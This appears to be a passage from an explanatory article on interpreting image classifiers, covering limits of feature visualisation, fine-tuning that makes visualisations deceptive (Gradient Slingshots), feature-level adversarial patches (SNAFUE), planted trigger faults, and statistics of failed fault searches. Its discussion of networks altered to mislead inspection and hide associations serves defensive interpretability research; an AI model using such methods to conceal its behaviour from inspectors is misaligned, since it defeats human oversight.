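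Their third argument is mathematical. A visualisation finds an input that maximises a function, which reveals very little about the function elsewhere. For example, between x = 0 and x = 1, f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰ both rise from a minimum of 0 to a maximum of 1, but at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is 0.11. Someone who knew only the two extremes could not tell whether the value at 0.8 was closer to the maximum or the minimum. The group proved similar results for neural networks in general, and recommended using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

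Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, later achieved the deception by fine-tuning alone, so inspecting the network's design would not reveal it. They made the visualisation for "wolf spider" in a ResNet-50 resemble a Dalmatian, while reducing accuracy by one percentage point. The photographs that most activated the unit still mostly showed spiders, so looking at natural examples could expose the deception. This check is not a complete defence, because other researchers have manipulated which natural examples activate a unit most, as Geirhos and colleagues point out.

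### What carries over to feature-level attacks

The percentages from the human experiments do not apply to feature-level attacks, because those experiments made pictures differently, studied channels inside the network, and concerned typical responses to photographs. Feature-level attacks are meant to find unusual inputs that produce a particular wrong answer. The photographs that most activate "cicada" will mostly show cicadas, even in a network with a planted link to forks. In the benchmark of planted faults, people identified natural-feature triggers about equally often from generated patches and from SNAFUE's natural photographs.

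In the covering experiment, looking at optimised pictures did not make people much better at identifying which part of an image mattered. There is likewise no reason to assume that people can reliably tell which feature matters in a patch full of circles, leaves and fur, so controlled tests are needed to find out.

Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical result applies to a patch on its own, since the patch is also just an input for which a function's output is high. It does not apply to the whole procedure, because each pasted object gives a measured output for another input. A random sample of such inputs supports an estimate for the population it came from, but that estimate is not guaranteed to hold for other kinds of picture.

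A deliberately altered network could also mislead a researcher using feature-level attacks. A circuit that recognised generated patches could make them show a misleading motif. Natural objects with that motif would then fail to fool the classifier, so the researcher would probably discover that the motif was misleading, but would not find the association that the circuit was hiding. A circuit that recognised the edges of pasted pictures would be harder to detect, but photographing the two real objects side by side would avoid those edges.

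SNAFUE matches patches to photographs by their activations in the penultimate layer, close to the output, where even the visualisations had begun to resemble natural images. The network may therefore have processed a matched patch and photograph differently in earlier layers. Researchers could check this by repeating the comparison of activations in those layers, using a patch and the natural object that is supposed to explain it.

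### When a search finds nothing

A failed search does not rule out a fault, but a researcher can estimate how common a missed fault could be. Suppose a researcher pastes an object into 50 randomly chosen photographs of bees and the classifier's answer never changes. The true rate at which the object changes the answer could still be almost 6%, because at that rate 50 failures in a row would happen about one time in 20. This limit applies only to that object and to photographs like those.

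How much a failed search over many objects tells us depends on how often the search misses a fault that is there. SNAFUE missed two of four planted triggers even when the exact images were in its pool. If it missed half of all faults, a failed search would lower a researcher's estimate of the chance of a fault from 30% to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or 18%. The real miss rate is uncertain because four triggers are very few and planted faults may not resemble ordinary ones.

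### From behaviour to mechanism

In the interview, Casper accepted that an adversarial example is a modest kind of interpretation that might not be rich or describe a mechanism. For example, the traffic light might activate a unit that responds to round, colourful things and raises the "fly" score, or it might activate units that lower the "bee" score.

Testing the traffic light on photographs of wasps can help distinguish these mechanisms. If it mainly raises the score for "fly", it should also push the wasps towards "fly". If it mainly lowers the score for "bee", it should have much less effect on them. To check whether a particular unit contributes to the effect, a researcher can set its activation to zero and paste in the traffic light again. If the classifier now outputs "bee" and still classifies ordinary flies correctly, the unit is probably part of the cause. If it still outputs "fly",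 other units may be enough to produce the effect.

Developers do not always need to know the mechanism behind a failure. They can collect more varied photographs of bees with only a description of what goes wrong. To edit the network directly, they need to know which part to change. Predicting how the network will respond to an untested object is also much safer with a known mechanism than with a list of objects that have fooled it so far.
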